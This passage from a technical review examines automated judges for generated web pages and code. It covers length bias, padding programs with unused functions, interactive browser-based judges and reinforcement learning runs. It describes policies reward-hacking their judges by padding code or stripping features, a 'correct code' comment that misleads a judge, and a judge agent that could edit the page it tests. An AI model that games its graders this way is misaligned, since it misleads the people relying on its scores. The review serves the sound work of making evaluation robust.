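The kind of pair probably matters more. Soumik's answers were meant to be equally good, so the verdict depends on length, but in an ordinary pair one answer is often clearly better. Human raters called a tie on 24% of the MT-Bench pairs that Soumik sampled. If Llama's bias toward longer answers affected only the tied pairs, the expected correlation would still be about 0.085.

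It is odd that all 21 judges show correlations so close to zero. If longer answers tend to contain more useful information, as Hu and colleagues' experiments with detailed answers suggest, even an unbiased judge should show some correlation on ordinary pairs. Chance would also produce errors of about 0.02 with 2,391 pairs.

The low figures may come from how the calculation combined the two answer orders. Suppose answer A is 100 words longer than answer B and the judge always picks the longer answer. It chooses the first position when A comes first and the second position when the order is reversed. If the calculation records the chosen position but keeps the length difference at +100 both times, the two verdicts cancel out and the correlation is zero, even though the judge chose entirely by length. There is no proof that this happened, but the figures are low enough to raise the possibility,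 which makes them weak evidence against length bias.

Results on pairs that people rated as ties also suggest that a bias remains. In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) converted Chatbot Arena conversations to speech and looked at tied pairs in which one transcript was at least five tokens longer. Every model they tested preferred the longer response. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, when annotators called a tie but the judge picked a winner, the judge chose the longer response 68.7% of the time, from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

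The same benchmark compares each judge's preference for length with that of human annotators. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 points more than the annotators did, and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9 points more. Two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them by about 2 points less than the annotators did. At least some of the models with near-zero correlations on MT-Bench therefore show a clear length bias on this benchmark.

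### Padding a program

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested judges of code on 200 programming-contest problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. A judge read the problem and one solution, then decided whether the program was correct. The researchers lengthened the code by adding functions that the program never calls. These don't change the program's behaviour, so the verdict should stay the same.

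Adding one unused function changed accuracy by about 3 points on average, in no consistent direction. Adding more of them had a clearer effect. The table shows how often Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted Python programs as correct.

| Unused functions added | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 50.3% |
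| 6 | 88.2% | 55.1% |
| 8 | 89.3% | 53.4% |

Adding eight unused functions made the programs more than five times their original length. This padding led the judge to accept more of both the correct and the incorrect programs, but it also made the judge worse at telling them apart, as the gap between its two acceptance rates narrowed from 43 to 36 points.

In Moon and colleagues' test, the unused functions were unrelated to the fault, yet they made the judge more likely to overlook it. This suggests an addition to the *kqw* model of padding, which assumed that a dead feature could earn credit only for its own checklist item. If a judge of web pages reacted the same way, a few hundred lines of unused code could also help the broken delete button on the to-do page pass.

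As Moon and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of apparent complexity, because the unused functions increase both. It also used short contest programs and a judge that is now old. A test closer to grading web pages would add unused style rules and scripts to pages with known faults.

Very short additions can also matter. A comment reading "correct code" at the top of the file lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on incorrect JavaScript programs from 56.7% to 44.4%. A length penalty would not fix this, because the comment adds almost no length. Asking Gemini to write test cases before giving a verdict helped only slightly. One unused function still lowered its accuracy on incorrect Python programs by 5.2 points, compared with 6.7 without the test cases, and its overall accuracy on unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

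*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested code judges by adding misleading cues to their prompts while keeping each pair of candidates fixed. One distracting cue lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy from 77.5% to 62.5% on the task of choosing between sets of unit tests. This result is a reason for developers to test a judge with the exact prompt they plan to use, but it does not show how the judge would react to longer code.

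### What a fixed test can miss

A small average bias does not limit what a policy can gain by searching for high scores. Suppose there are ten ways to pad a page. Nine lower the score by 0.01 each, and the tenth raises it by 0.09. A test that samples all ten equally will measure an average effect of zero. A policy that tries all ten during training can learn to use the tenth every time and gain 0.09 per page.

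The tests also cover a limited range of lengths. Moon and colleagues would have found no clear direction if they had added only one unused function, but a policy could add more. A result for one task also may not hold for another. GPT-4o showed almost no preference for padded text answers, yet its accuracy on questions about images differed by 33 points depending on whether the longer answer was right.

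Length may also decide a larger share of comparisons in training than in ranking. Manakul and colleagues found that GPT-4o's audio version ranked speech systems much as people did, with a correlation above 0.9, despite its preference for longer responses. They say this is partly because the bias mainly affects close pairs, and ties made up only about 20% of their data. Close comparisons are likely to be more common in reinforcement learning, because the outputs come from the same policy and answer the same request.

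Fixed tests can also overstate the risk of length exploitation. A policy may never produce the kind of padding that its judge overrates, or the reward for working features may outweigh the reward for padding.

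## How an interactive judge runs a page in a browser

Clicking "delete" on the to-do page exposes a fault that a judge can easily miss when reading the code. To find it this way, the judge has to add a task and then decide to click "delete". Interactive judges differ mainly in how they decide which actions to take.

### The Qwen pipeline on the to-do page

*The Verification Horizon* describes an interactive judge in which a planning model writes a list of actions, a browser carries them out, and a judge model scores the recording.

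Before planning starts, a preprocessing step opens the page and collects its accessibility tree, the browser's current state and the page's keyboard listeners. The accessibility tree is an outline of the page that browsers provide for screen readers. If the to-do list starts empty, the tree contains a heading, a text field named "New task" and an "Add" button. Keyboard listeners are pieces of code that respond to key presses. A screenshot doesn't show them, so without them the planner might not know that Enter adds a task or that the arrow keys steer a character in a game.

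The preprocessing step also produces two checklists, one for critical requirements and one for details. For the to-do page, adding, ticking off and deleting tasks would presumably be critical, and a suitable heading would be a detail.

The planner then writes the whole action list in one pass, using a fixed set of operations such as clicking, scrolling, hovering, filling in a form and pressing a key. The accessibility tree doesn't contain a delete button yet because the task list is empty, so the planner has to predict that one will appear beside each new task.

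Playwright, a browser automation tool, carries out the actions in order. After each one, it saves a screenshot, any changes to the page's elements and any messages from the console, where browsers report errors. The table shows an invented plan for the to-do page and the trace it might produce.

| Step | Planned action | Screenshot afterwards | Change in the page | Console |
|---|---|---|---|---|
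| 1 | Type "Buy milk" in the "New task" field | Text in the field | Field value | Empty |
| 2 | Press Enter | "Buy milk" in the list, with a tick box and a "delete" button | One list item added | Empty |
| 3 | Type "Call Sam" in the field | Text in the field | Field value | Empty |
| 4 | Press Enter | Both tasks in the list | One list item added | Empty |
| 5 | Click the tick box beside "Buy milk" | "Buy milk" crossed out | Item marked as done | Empty |
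| 6 | Click "delete" beside "Buy milk" | Both tasks still in the list | None | Empty |

Step 6 reveals the fault. The console stays empty, so the judge has to notice that the list didn't change. On a working page, the second task lets the judge check that "delete" removes the right item.

In the last stage, the judge model receives the source code, the checklist and frames sampled from the recording. *The Verification Horizon* says the judge resists length exploitation because its reward comes from runtime behaviour rather than source code. That is only partly true, because the judge still reads the code. Padding could still affect the score, particularly for features that the plan didn't cover.

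The Qwen Team chose a one-pass plan because an agent that consults a model after every action is expensive and can compound its own mistakes. But mistakes can also compound in a fixed plan. If the page ignores Enter and requires a click on "Add", step 2 adds nothing, the later steps have nothing to tick or delete, and the trace contains no evidence about deletion. A working page can also look broken if it opens a "Delete this task?" window after step 6, because the plan ends without confirming the deletion and the last screenshot still shows the task.

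The plan also depends on whether the planner receives the checklist that the judge will use for scoring. In the main description of the pipeline it does, but an appendix describes this as an optional improvement. Without the checklist, a planner could use its actions on other controls and never click "delete".

### States, observations and traces

Chi and colleagues give a formal description that covers all these designs. They write the browser environment as

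$$\mathcal{E} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \Omega, f).$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states the application can be in, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible actions, and $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, which are screenshots in their work. The function *f* gives the next state, so that $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. A run produces the trace

$$\tau = \big((o_t, \rho_t, a_t)\big)_{t=0}^{T},$$

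where $o_t$ is the screenshot at step *t*, $a_t$ is the action, and $\rho_t$ is any reasoning the agent wrote down.

A screenshot doesn't capture a page's whole state. Suppose another version of the to-do page removes a deleted task from the screen but not from the browser's storage. The screenshot after the click looks right, but the task comes back when the user reloads the page. *JoyFrontBench* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 front-end problems, therefore requires saved changes to survive a reload when this is part of the specification.

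Chi and colleagues distinguish three ways of choosing actions. Leaving out the written reasoning, they are:

| Method | Rule | Information used |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass plan | $a_{0:T} = \pi(o_0, i, c)$ | First screenshot, instructions *i* and, if available, source code *c* |
| Closed-loop agent | $a_t \sim \pi(\tau_{<t}, i)$ | Everything in the trace so far, and the instructions |
| Random interaction | $a_t \sim \operatorname{Unif}(C(o_t))$ | The set *C* of controls visible at that moment |

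In this table, π is the rule that operates the page. It is separate from the policy in training, which writes the page.

### Closed-loop agents

A closed-loop agent looks at the page after each action before choosing the next, so it could recover from both problems that made the fixed plan fail. If Enter does nothing, it can click "Add", and if a confirmation window opens, it can confirm.

*GLM-5* (2026), a report by a team at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University on the language model of that name, describes an interactive judge. The judge first builds the project and checks for syntax, dependency and compatibility errors. If the project runs, an agent with Playwright and command-line tools tests each checklist item by using the application. For GLM-5's plain HTML projects, 76.3% of checklist items passed, but 38.9% of projects passed every item.

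Chi and colleagues' closed-loop agent receives the user's request and a new screenshot after each action, but not the source code. Their one-pass planner receives the code because it has to predict how the page will respond. Both can take up to 30 steps per page in the main experiments. A step can be a click or a whole sequence of key presses, so typing "Buy milk" can take one step. The closed-loop agent has to explain each action in one sentence of fewer than 25 words. It can stop early, but it is prompted to try every feature first.

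*WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent, Claude Code, to operate a real browser. A language model first writes a checklist with the actions to perform, the expected results and the points available. The checklist then stays fixed so the agent cannot adjust the criteria to suit the page. The agent uses the website and saves screenshots, console logs and copies of the page's structure.

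The agent also writes its own JavaScript tests. For the to-do page, a test could count the tasks, click "delete" and check that the count has fallen by one. If the test looks for a button named "delete-task" but the button is named "remove-item", the agent may change the name in the test but not the expected result. When a test fails, the agent inspects the code to find out why and tries again before giving a score.

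Scripted tests and ordinary clicks can catch different faults. A script can count 200 list items exactly, which is difficult to do from a screenshot. But a script can also trigger a button covered by an invisible layer, and so miss the fact that users can't click it. Lei and colleagues use both partly because scripts miss visual problems, while browser interaction alone is inefficient for checking complicated conditions.

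In *FRONTALK*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) give their agent tools for cropping and comparing images, which help it detect small visual changes such as a button that darkens slightly under the mouse pointer. To measure usability, they also have the agent act as a first-time visitor who explores the site and makes up tasks to try. Another model then compares the recordings from two sites and decides which was easier to use.

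An agent can make mistakes of its own, such as clicking just beside a button. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that records every action in detail to help with this problem. For a click, the record includes the element that was hit and its position on the page. The judge model can then tell a missed click from one that reached the button and had no effect. The judge also has a separate category for actions that the page rightly rejects, such as an illegal move in a game.

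Wang and colleagues' agent sees more of the page's internals than Chi and colleagues' agent. Before each action, it receives a screenshot, the first 12,000 characters of source code, a list of up to 40 controls and a history of earlier actions. It also predicts what will happen, and the judge model receives that prediction with a warning not to treat it as fact. During training, the agent gets only eight turns per page. The six-step plan for the to-do page would use most of them, leaving few to recover from a mistake or try anything else.

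### Random interaction

Random interaction doesn't need a model to choose actions. Chi and colleagues' program lists the visible, enabled controls, such as links, buttons and text fields, and picks one at random. If it picks a text field, it clicks it and types a phrase from a small fixed list. It presses Page Down instead with a probability of 0.12, which can bring more controls into view. It keeps at most 200 controls as candidates, and if it finds none, it clicks arbitrary points and presses keys.

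This can work well on a simple page. Suppose the to-do list contains one task, so the visible controls are the text field, "Add", a tick box and "delete". If these four controls stay the same, each action has a 0.88 × 1/4 = 0.22 chance of clicking "delete". The chance of at least one such click in 20 actions is

$$1 - (1 - 0.22)^{20} \approx 0.99.$$

If the page also has 40 visible links, the chance falls to 0.02 per action and to about 33% over 20 actions. Padding a page with visible controls can therefore make a program that acts at random less likely to find a dead button. Unused code doesn't have this effect because it adds nothing to click.

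Random interaction also works poorly for tasks that need steps in a particular order. A random phrase in an email field will probably fail the form's checks, so the program may never reach the next screen. Games are harder still because many have no buttons to list, so Chi and colleagues' program instead draws from 12 general actions, including clicking at random positions and pressing or holding keys such as the arrow keys and Space.

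### Controlling the page's clock

A closed-loop agent may need several seconds to choose an action, and an ordinary page keeps running in the meantime. Suppose a better version of the to-do page shows an "Undo" button for five seconds after each deletion. If the model takes eight seconds to respond, the button disappears before the agent can click it. The same page would pass with a faster response, so its score would depend partly on how busy the model's servers were. Similarly, in a game, the player's character might die while the agent is deciding where to move.

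Wang and colleagues avoid this by replacing the page's clock with a virtual one, which Playwright provides. The clock stands still during model calls and moves forward only when the judging program advances it. After a click, the program advances the clock by 50 milliseconds and takes a screenshot. For actions with a set duration, such as holding down a key, it enforces a minimum:

$$\ell = \max(\ell_{\text{requested}},\; 2\Delta + 25\text{ ms}),$$

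where Δ is the interval between the clock's frames. The action therefore lasts for more than two frames, which gives the page time to respond.

Chi and colleagues do something similar for games. They add a small program that controls the game's timers, animations and clocks. The game pauses between actions, and each ordinary action advances it by 500 milliseconds. Longer waits and key holds take several steps. The agent can therefore play at its own pace, but it gets only two actions per second of game time, which may be too few for a fast game.

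Other web applications run in real time in the experiments, and the program lets the page settle after each action. But the prompt for these applications tells the agent that the app is paused while it thinks. An agent that relies on this could mistake a message's scheduled disappearance for a fault.

The time between the action and the screenshot also matters. If a deleted task takes 300 milliseconds to fade out, a screenshot taken after 50 milliseconds still shows it, and a working delete button appears broken. Wang and colleagues' agent can choose to wait, but that uses one of its eight turns.

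A one-pass plan mostly avoids the problem of slow model calls because no calls happen between actions. Even with the clock stopped, a page may not behave the same way on every run. A card game may shuffle differently, and a page that loads data from another server depends on that server's response.

### Keeping the page and the judge apart

Each page needs to start without data left over from earlier pages. If two to-do pages save their tasks under the same name in the browser's storage, tasks from the first could appear in the second. Wang and colleagues therefore load every page in a fresh browser context, which works like a new private window with its own cookies and storage. Chi and colleagues give each candidate page a separate context when they compare two pages.

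A browser context doesn't protect files on the computer, so a judge agent with command-line tools could change the application while investigating a failed test. It might even repair a broken delete button and then record that the button works. Qiao and colleagues run the evaluation in a separate Docker container, an isolated environment with its own file system. They mount the submitted application, the specification and the scoring policy as read-only, so the agent can't edit them. Chi and colleagues instead tell their browser agent in its prompt not to read or edit files, which is weaker protection if the agent has tools that could do so.

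### Credit only for tested behaviour

Qiao and colleagues require the judge to support every claim about behaviour with evidence from running the page. Otherwise, the judge could run the page but still give full credit because the delete function looks right in the code. The researchers accept source code as sufficient evidence only for criteria they marked in advance as checkable from code.

A separate program that uses no language model audits the judge's records. It checks that every criterion has a verdict and that the evidence exists and is of the right kind. If the judge passed "delete removes the task" by citing a line of code, the audit would flag the verdict. The judge then gets up to three rounds to collect the missing evidence, and it can change a verdict only if the new evidence supports the change. A criterion that still lacks valid evidence gets zero. Lei and colleagues likewise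 discard scores unsupported by a screenshot, test result or console log.

The effect on padding depends on how often the judge tries each feature. In the earlier model, *q* was the chance that the judge credits a dead feature. Let *p* be the chance that an interactive judge tries the feature, *q*<sub>1</sub> the chance of false credit after trying it, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the chance of false credit from the code alone. Then

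$$q = p\,q_1 + (1-p)\,q_0.$$

Suppose the judge tries 80% of features and wrongly credits 5% of the dead ones it tries. It grades the rest from the code alone and credits 60% of the dead ones, as in the earlier example. The overall chance that a dead feature gets credit is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.16. Under a rule that untested features earn nothing, the chance falls to 0.04. The table uses these invented numbers, gives each feature a weight of 0.04, and assumes the judge always credits a working feature unless that rule forbids it.

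| Judge | Average reward for a dead feature | Extra reward for making it work |
|---|---|---|
| Static, reads code only | 0.0240 | 0.0160 |
| Interactive, relies on code for untested features | 0.0064 | 0.0336 |
| Interactive, gives untested features no credit | 0.0016 | 0.0304 |

Refusing credit for untested features cuts the reward for a dead feature to a quarter. It also slightly reduces the value of making the feature work, because the judge gives no credit to the 20% of working features that it doesn't try. Extra rounds of evidence collection, like those in *JoyFrontBench*, can reduce this loss by raising *p*.

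### When a page fails to launch

If a page never opens, a judge has no behaviour to test and needs a rule for what to score. These rules differ considerably between judges.

| Judge | Failure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *GLM-5* | Project doesn't build or run | The agent doesn't test it interactively |
| Lei and colleagues | Project doesn't build or launch | Function and appearance get zero |
| Lei and colleagues | Page crashes during testing | Untestable functions get zero, and appearance is scored from the first view |
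| Qiao and colleagues | Application doesn't launch | It fails overall, but can keep credit for criteria that are checkable from code |
| Wang and colleagues | Page is blank or has crashed | The score can't exceed 10 out of 100 |
| Chi and colleagues, in training | No build, failed build, crash or failed display | Fixed rewards of −5, −4.5, −4 and −3.5 |

Chi and colleagues needed fixed penalties because their reward model was trained only on pages that worked well enough for people to compare, so it might have scored a complete failure unpredictably. The penalties also differ by type of failure. A page that builds but doesn't display gets a higher reward than one that doesn't build, so the policy can still learn from a training group in which every page fails.

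An evaluation can also fail because of infrastructure problems unrelated to the page. Qiao and colleagues rerun these evaluations, but give a score of zero if the results are still missing. In training, such a zero would penalise the policy for a fault in the judge's infrastructure.

### What the judge model still decides

Running the page gives direct evidence that the delete button did nothing. A model may still decide which requirements go on the checklist, which controls to try and what the recording means. Qiao and colleagues' audit can show that a screenshot exists, but not whether the judge misread it.

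*JoyFrontBench* includes an animation of an octopus playing the drums. Evaluators sampled the animation as it ran and found that the drum surfaces did not respond in time with the sticks. The octopus's arms also did not taper naturally. Running the page helps a judge find the first fault, but the second is a matter of appearance that a judge could assess almost as well from a screenshot. For subjective questions of presentation, Qiao and colleagues have the judge compare the page with a reference version and choose "Good", "Same" or "Bad".

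The scoring formula can also change how much a fault matters. Lei and colleagues use the harmonic mean of the item scores, which gives low scores more influence than an ordinary average does. Suppose the to-do page gets ten out of ten on nine items and zero for deletion. The ordinary average is 90%. Lei and colleagues replace a zero with one point to keep the formula defined, so the harmonic mean is

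$$\frac{10}{9 \times 1 + 1/0.1} = \frac{10}{19} \approx 53\%.$$

This limits how far minor features can make up for a broken one. But the formula treats every item the same way, so a zero for a missing footer would have the same effect as a zero for the broken feature if both items had a maximum of ten points.

Wang and colleagues instead let a model set an upper limit on the page's score. One model first scores each action from the screenshots before and after it. A second model reads those assessments, without seeing the screenshots, and scores the page on seven qualities. Interaction reliability and fit with the request each count for 20%. Suppose the to-do page gets 60 for reliability, 70 for fit and 95 for everything else. Its weighted score is

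$$0.2 \times 60 + 0.2 \times 70 + 0.6 \times 95 = 83.$$

Under the guidelines, the second model can then cap the score at 70 if a prominent required feature doesn't work, or at 80 if only secondary features are unreliable. The cap for the to-do page would be 70 if the model considers deletion a prominent feature and 80 if it considers deletion secondary.

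## Training runs that use the judge's score as the reward

Researchers cannot tell from a test on fixed answers whether a policy will learn to exploit its judge, so they also train the policy with the judge's score as the reward and measure its output.

### Code length under three judges

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team describes reinforcement learning runs against two static judges, one visual and one hybrid, and an interactive judge. Going by their names, the visual judge probably scored screenshots and the hybrid judge probably scored both screenshots and code. For each run, the team plotted the policy's frontend coding score and output length.

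Under the static judges, the policy wrote more and more CSS and JavaScript. Under the interactive judge, the length of this code stayed stable and the policy reached higher test scores. The lower scores under the static judges suggest that the extra code brought no matching gain in quality, which makes length exploitation more likely. Growth in code alone wouldn't prove it, because a fuller page needs more code.

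The Qwen Team published these results as curves without a table of figures, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size. Its cause is also uncertain. The interactive judge has a recording of the page in use, but it also reads the source code and scores against checklists that its own pipeline writes. Its advantage could come from the clicks, from seeing the page in motion or from the checklists. If the interactive judge also produced the test scores, the comparison would favour the policy trained on its scores.

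The growth under the visual judge is harder to explain than the growth under the hybrid one. A judge that sees only screenshots can't reward code directly, so extra code could raise the score only by changing how the page looks, perhaps by adding more gradients, cards and decorative sections. If so, hiding the code from a judge would not be enough to stop the growth.

### Fine-tuning on the best of four pages

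The Qwen Team also tested the interactive judge as a filter for training data. An intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus wrote four pages per request, the judge picked the best, and the team fine-tuned the model on the picks. The model's score on WebDev Human Eval, an internal benchmark that people grade, rose from 78 to 84. Its rating on QwenWebBench, an internal automated benchmark, rose from 1509 to 1545. If that rating follows the usual Elo scale, a 36-point gain means the fine-tuned model would win about 55% of comparisons with the earlier version.

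The human result is stronger evidence than the benchmark result. An automated benchmark may reward some of the same features as the interactive judge, so a model fine-tuned on pages that judge picked could gain points on the benchmark even if people see little improvement. But neither result shows that running the pages caused the improvement. A static judge might have picked pages that were just as good, and the team did not fine-tune another copy of the model on a static judge's picks.

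Picking the best of four is also a mild test of length exploitation. If page lengths are normally distributed, the longest of four pages is on average about one standard deviation longer than the mean, so even a judge that chose entirely by length could lengthen the training data by only that much in one round. Reinforcement learning repeats the selection at every update, so the policy's pages can get longer each time.

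The team later used the interactive judge in the full training of Qwen3.7-Max. At release, the model ranked fourth on Code Arena, a public leaderboard for frontend coding. That rank reflects everything in the model's training, so it is weak evidence about the judge.

### A reward model that never sees the code

In a more controlled comparison, Chi and colleagues trained one reward model to score websites from code alone and another to score them from interaction traces alone, then used each to train a policy. Both reward models learned from human votes on 20,160 pairs of websites. Both policies started from Qwen3.5-9B and were trained with the same settings.

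Each training batch contained 384 prompts, and the policy wrote eight websites for each. To keep costs down, the researchers produced the traces with the simple program that picks random controls. They left out games because random actions rarely get far in them. Training ran for 35 steps, roughly one pass through 14,000 prompts.

On 600 test prompts, the policy trained on interaction built a working project 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.3% for the policy trained on code. The difference of about 43 projects is larger than the choice of test prompts would normally produce by chance. The interaction-trained policy also wrote 35.7% less code.

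Chi and colleagues describe this last figure both as a reduction in code and as a reduction in the growth of code. Suppose the original model wrote 1,000 lines and training on the code-only reward raised this to 2,000. On the first reading, the interaction-trained policy would write about 1,290 lines, and on the second about 1,640. On either reading, it wrote considerably less than the policy trained on the code-only reward.

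Both policies received the same fixed penalties for projects that failed to build or display, so the penalties don't explain the gap in build success. Longer projects may fail more often because they have more places for an error to stop the build. Both policies also had a penalty for very long responses, but it probably had little effect on ordinary padding, because the limit was 65,536 tokens and, in its standard form, this penalty starts only in the last 4,096 tokens before the limit.

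An automated judge then compared the interaction-trained policy with the original model. Among websites that built and displayed properly, the trained policy's win rate rose by 6.7 points. Chi and colleagues argue that leaving out failures understates the benefit, which would be true if the trained policy also fails less often than the original model. They estimate that the gain equals more than 50 points on Arena's leaderboard. However, they describe the interaction-trained policy's quality as comparable to that of the policy trained on code. The advantage over a static reward is therefore shorter code and fewer failed builds, with no clear sign of better websites.

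The experiment also trained each policy only once, with the same random seed, and another seed might give a different gap. The interaction-only reward model both gains a recording and loses the code, and a third reward model that saw only a screenshot would help separate the effects of these two changes. A policy trained with it might also write less code, because unused functions don't show up in a screenshot, although the Qwen Team's visual judge gives some reason to doubt this.

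### Clicking as feedback for repairs

A judge's feedback can also help a model fix a page without any training. Chi and colleagues tested this on games in which users had complained about specific faults. An agent running GPT 5.6 Luna tried to repair the faults and checked its own work over five rounds. One version checked by playing the game, and the other by reading the code.

A stronger model, GPT 5.6 Sol, then played the repaired games and judged which faults had been fixed. It counted 75.5% of the faults as fixed when the agent had played the game, and 55.4% when the agent had only read the code. The agent that played the game was already ahead after the first round. Its reports of its own success also matched GPT 5.6 Sol's verdicts more closely, so it was less likely to say a broken feature was fixed.

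The final check also used interaction, which could have favoured the agent that used interaction itself. But that agent also did better when GPT 5.6 Sol judged the repairs from the code alone. The exact percentages are less certain, because GPT 5.6 Sol misses some faults even when it plays the game.

In *WebGen-Agent*, Lu, Ren and colleagues (2025) found a smaller benefit in a similar loop for websites. They measured it on WebGen-Bench, which has 101 website requests and 647 test cases that an agent carries out in a browser. With only error messages as feedback, the model DeepSeek-V3 reached 45.9% accuracy. Comments on a screenshot raised this to 46.6%, and reports from an agent that used the site raised it to 49.9%.

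Edits based on the same reports lowered the sites' appearance score from 3.6 to 3.4 out of 5. Lu and colleagues suggest that fixing a function sometimes damaged the layout or introduced errors. When they let the system return to earlier versions and keep the best one, appearance recovered to 3.8 and accuracy rose to 52.6%. A repair loop can undo bad edits because it keeps old versions of the site. In reinforcement learning, each update changes the policy itself, so an interactive reward that doesn't account for appearance can do more lasting damage.

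### Working pages that look worse

Wang and colleagues saw this damage when they trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to write browser games and other interactive pages. Their closed-loop agent and its judge gave each page a score from 0 to 100. The policy trained on 640 requests, mostly for games, and wrote five pages for each.

With this score as the only reward, functionality on a separate set of 156 game requests rose from 56.1 to 60.5, but aesthetics fell from 81.5 to 71.3, and the average of the two fell from 68.8 to 65.9. The policy learned to simplify its pages, keeping a few interactions that were easy to confirm and dropping visual structure and other features. Accuracy on WebGen-Bench rose from 48.8% to 52.2% over the same training, so a researcher who looked only at that benchmark would have missed the decline.

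A policy can gain reward from a static judge by padding a page with features that don't work. With an interactive judge, it can hack the reward in the opposite direction, by leaving features out, because each extra feature is another thing that can fail during the test. A plain page with three reliable buttons may score higher than a rich page with ten buttons, two of them broken.

Wang and colleagues attribute the decline in appearance to the judge, which tends to overlook it when the functions improve. The scoring formula may also have contributed. Aesthetics counts for 15% of the score and interaction reliability for 20%, so a 10-point drop in aesthetics lowers the total by 1.5 points, and a 7.5-point gain in reliability offsets it. Even a judge that scores the decline accurately could therefore give the plainer page a higher total.

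A policy also has to come across a loophole before training can reinforce it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that, in small models trained on mathematics problems, the first loophole a policy exploited was one it already produced fairly often and the judge often accepted. Policies probably produce both long pages and plain pages fairly often, since their outputs vary in length and detail from the start.

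### A penalty based on a reference screenshot

To stop the decline in appearance, Wang and colleagues added a comparison that they call Visual Anchor. Before training, another model writes a reference page for every request, and the agent tries it out in the same way as the policy's pages. The program then takes the highest-scoring screenshot from each session, so that it doesn't compare a finished game with a start screen. A judge looks at the two screenshots and estimates how much worse the policy's page looks. The reward becomes

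$$r = \frac{R - D}{100},$$

where *R* is the score from using the page and *D* is the visual decline, also from 0 to 100.

In a hypothetical example, a plain version of the to-do page scores 80 in use but looks noticeably worse than the reference, so *D* is 30. A richer version scores 75 and looks as good as the reference, so *D* is 0. The plain page scores higher before the penalty, but its reward after the penalty is 0.50, compared with 0.75 for the richer page.

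The penalty applies only when a page looks worse than the reference. A page that looks better gets the same *D* of zero as one that looks equally good, so this term gives the policy no incentive to keep adding decoration. The judge's prompt also includes an instruction not to penalise small or doubtful differences.

The table shows the effects of the penalty and of another change to the training method. The aesthetics and functionality scores are for games.

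| Reward | WebGen-Bench accuracy | Aesthetics | Functionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 81.5 | 56.1 |
| Interactive judge alone | 52.2% | 71.3 | 60.5 |
| With a penalty, reference by the original model | 55.5% | 82.7 | 57.3 |
| With a penalty, reference by GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 82.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.5 reference and credit for code that ran | 56.9% | 87.5 | 63.2 |

Both kinds of reference restored aesthetics to slightly above the starting level but lost part of the gain in functionality, which fell from 60.5 to 58.2 with GPT-5.5 references and to 57.3 with the weaker references from the original model. The quality of the reference mattered more as training went on. Several measures later got worse with the original model's references, while the run with GPT-5.5 references stayed fairly stable. A weak reference leaves the policy room to simplify its pages before the penalty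 applies.

### Rewards for appearance and behaviour together

Lu and colleagues came closest to comparing a screenshot judge with an interactive judge. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on about 700 website-building examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 500 requests. The reward was a screenshot score in one run, a score from an agent that used the site in another, and the sum of both in a third.

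| Reward | WebGen-Bench accuracy | Appearance, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 38.9% | 3.4 |
| Screenshot score | 40.2% | 3.5 |
| Score from using the site | 40.4% | 3.4 |
| Both scores | 45.4% | 3.7 |

Models trained with the interactive reward and the screenshot reward differed by only 0.2 points, or about one test case out of 647, so in this experiment the interactive reward was no better, even at making functions work. Training with both rewards gained 6.5 points over the starting model, more than twice the sum of their separate gains. Some of that may be chance, since the table has one figure per reward.

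The same vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, gave the feedback in training and ran the functional tests in the benchmark, so it could miss the same faults in both. The model is also fairly weak by current standards, and the interactive score may have been too noisy for the policy to learn much from it alone.

### When the code still grows

The Qwen Team found that code length stayed stable under an interactive judge, but in Lu and colleagues' experiment, the number of files and lines in the models' websites rose after fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning. This happened with both Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen3-8B. Lu and colleagues interpret the growth as greater complexity, in line with the models' better performance. However, the reward included a screenshot score, so part of the growth may have come from static grading.

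Wang and colleagues also found that code got longer. Average page size grew 17% over training with their full method, from 33.27 to 38.96 kilobytes. They have some evidence about what the code did, because their program records which JavaScript functions run in response to the agent's actions during each test and keeps the records for successful actions. The code in those functions grew 21%, from 7.37 to 8.94 kilobytes.

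The code known to support successful actions grew slightly faster than the pages as a whole. This is a better sign than growth in size alone, but that code accounts for only about 1.6 of the 5.7 added kilobytes. The rest isn't necessarily padding, because these records never include style rules or animations that run without user action.

The full method uses the same records to decide which parts of a page to reinforce. Group Relative Policy Optimization normally applies one advantage, the page's standing relative to its group, to every token on the page. A dead feature on a good page is therefore reinforced as strongly as a working one. Wang and colleagues instead give each token the weight

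$$w = 1 + 0.5\,\operatorname{sgn}(A)\,0.9^{\,d},$$

where *A* is the page's advantage and *d* is the number of function calls between the token's function and the innermost function that ran. For code that did not run in a successful action, the second term is zero. The program then rescales the weights so that their average on each page stays at 1.

When a page scores above its group average, code in the innermost function starts with a weight of 1.5 and unused code with 1. When a page scores below the average, the innermost code starts with 0.5, so the update discourages working code less than the rest. A function that nothing calls gets neither the higher weight on a good page nor the lower weight on a bad one. This should weaken the incentive to pad, although the researchers designed the weighting to speed up learning and did not test whether it reduces padding.

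These weights did speed up learning. The policy reached about 56% to 57% on WebGen-Bench after 30 steps with them, compared with about 70 steps without them. Some of the large improvement in the last row of the earlier table may therefore reflect faster learning, because the researchers evaluated the final version after 40 steps.

### How accurate an interactive judge needs to be

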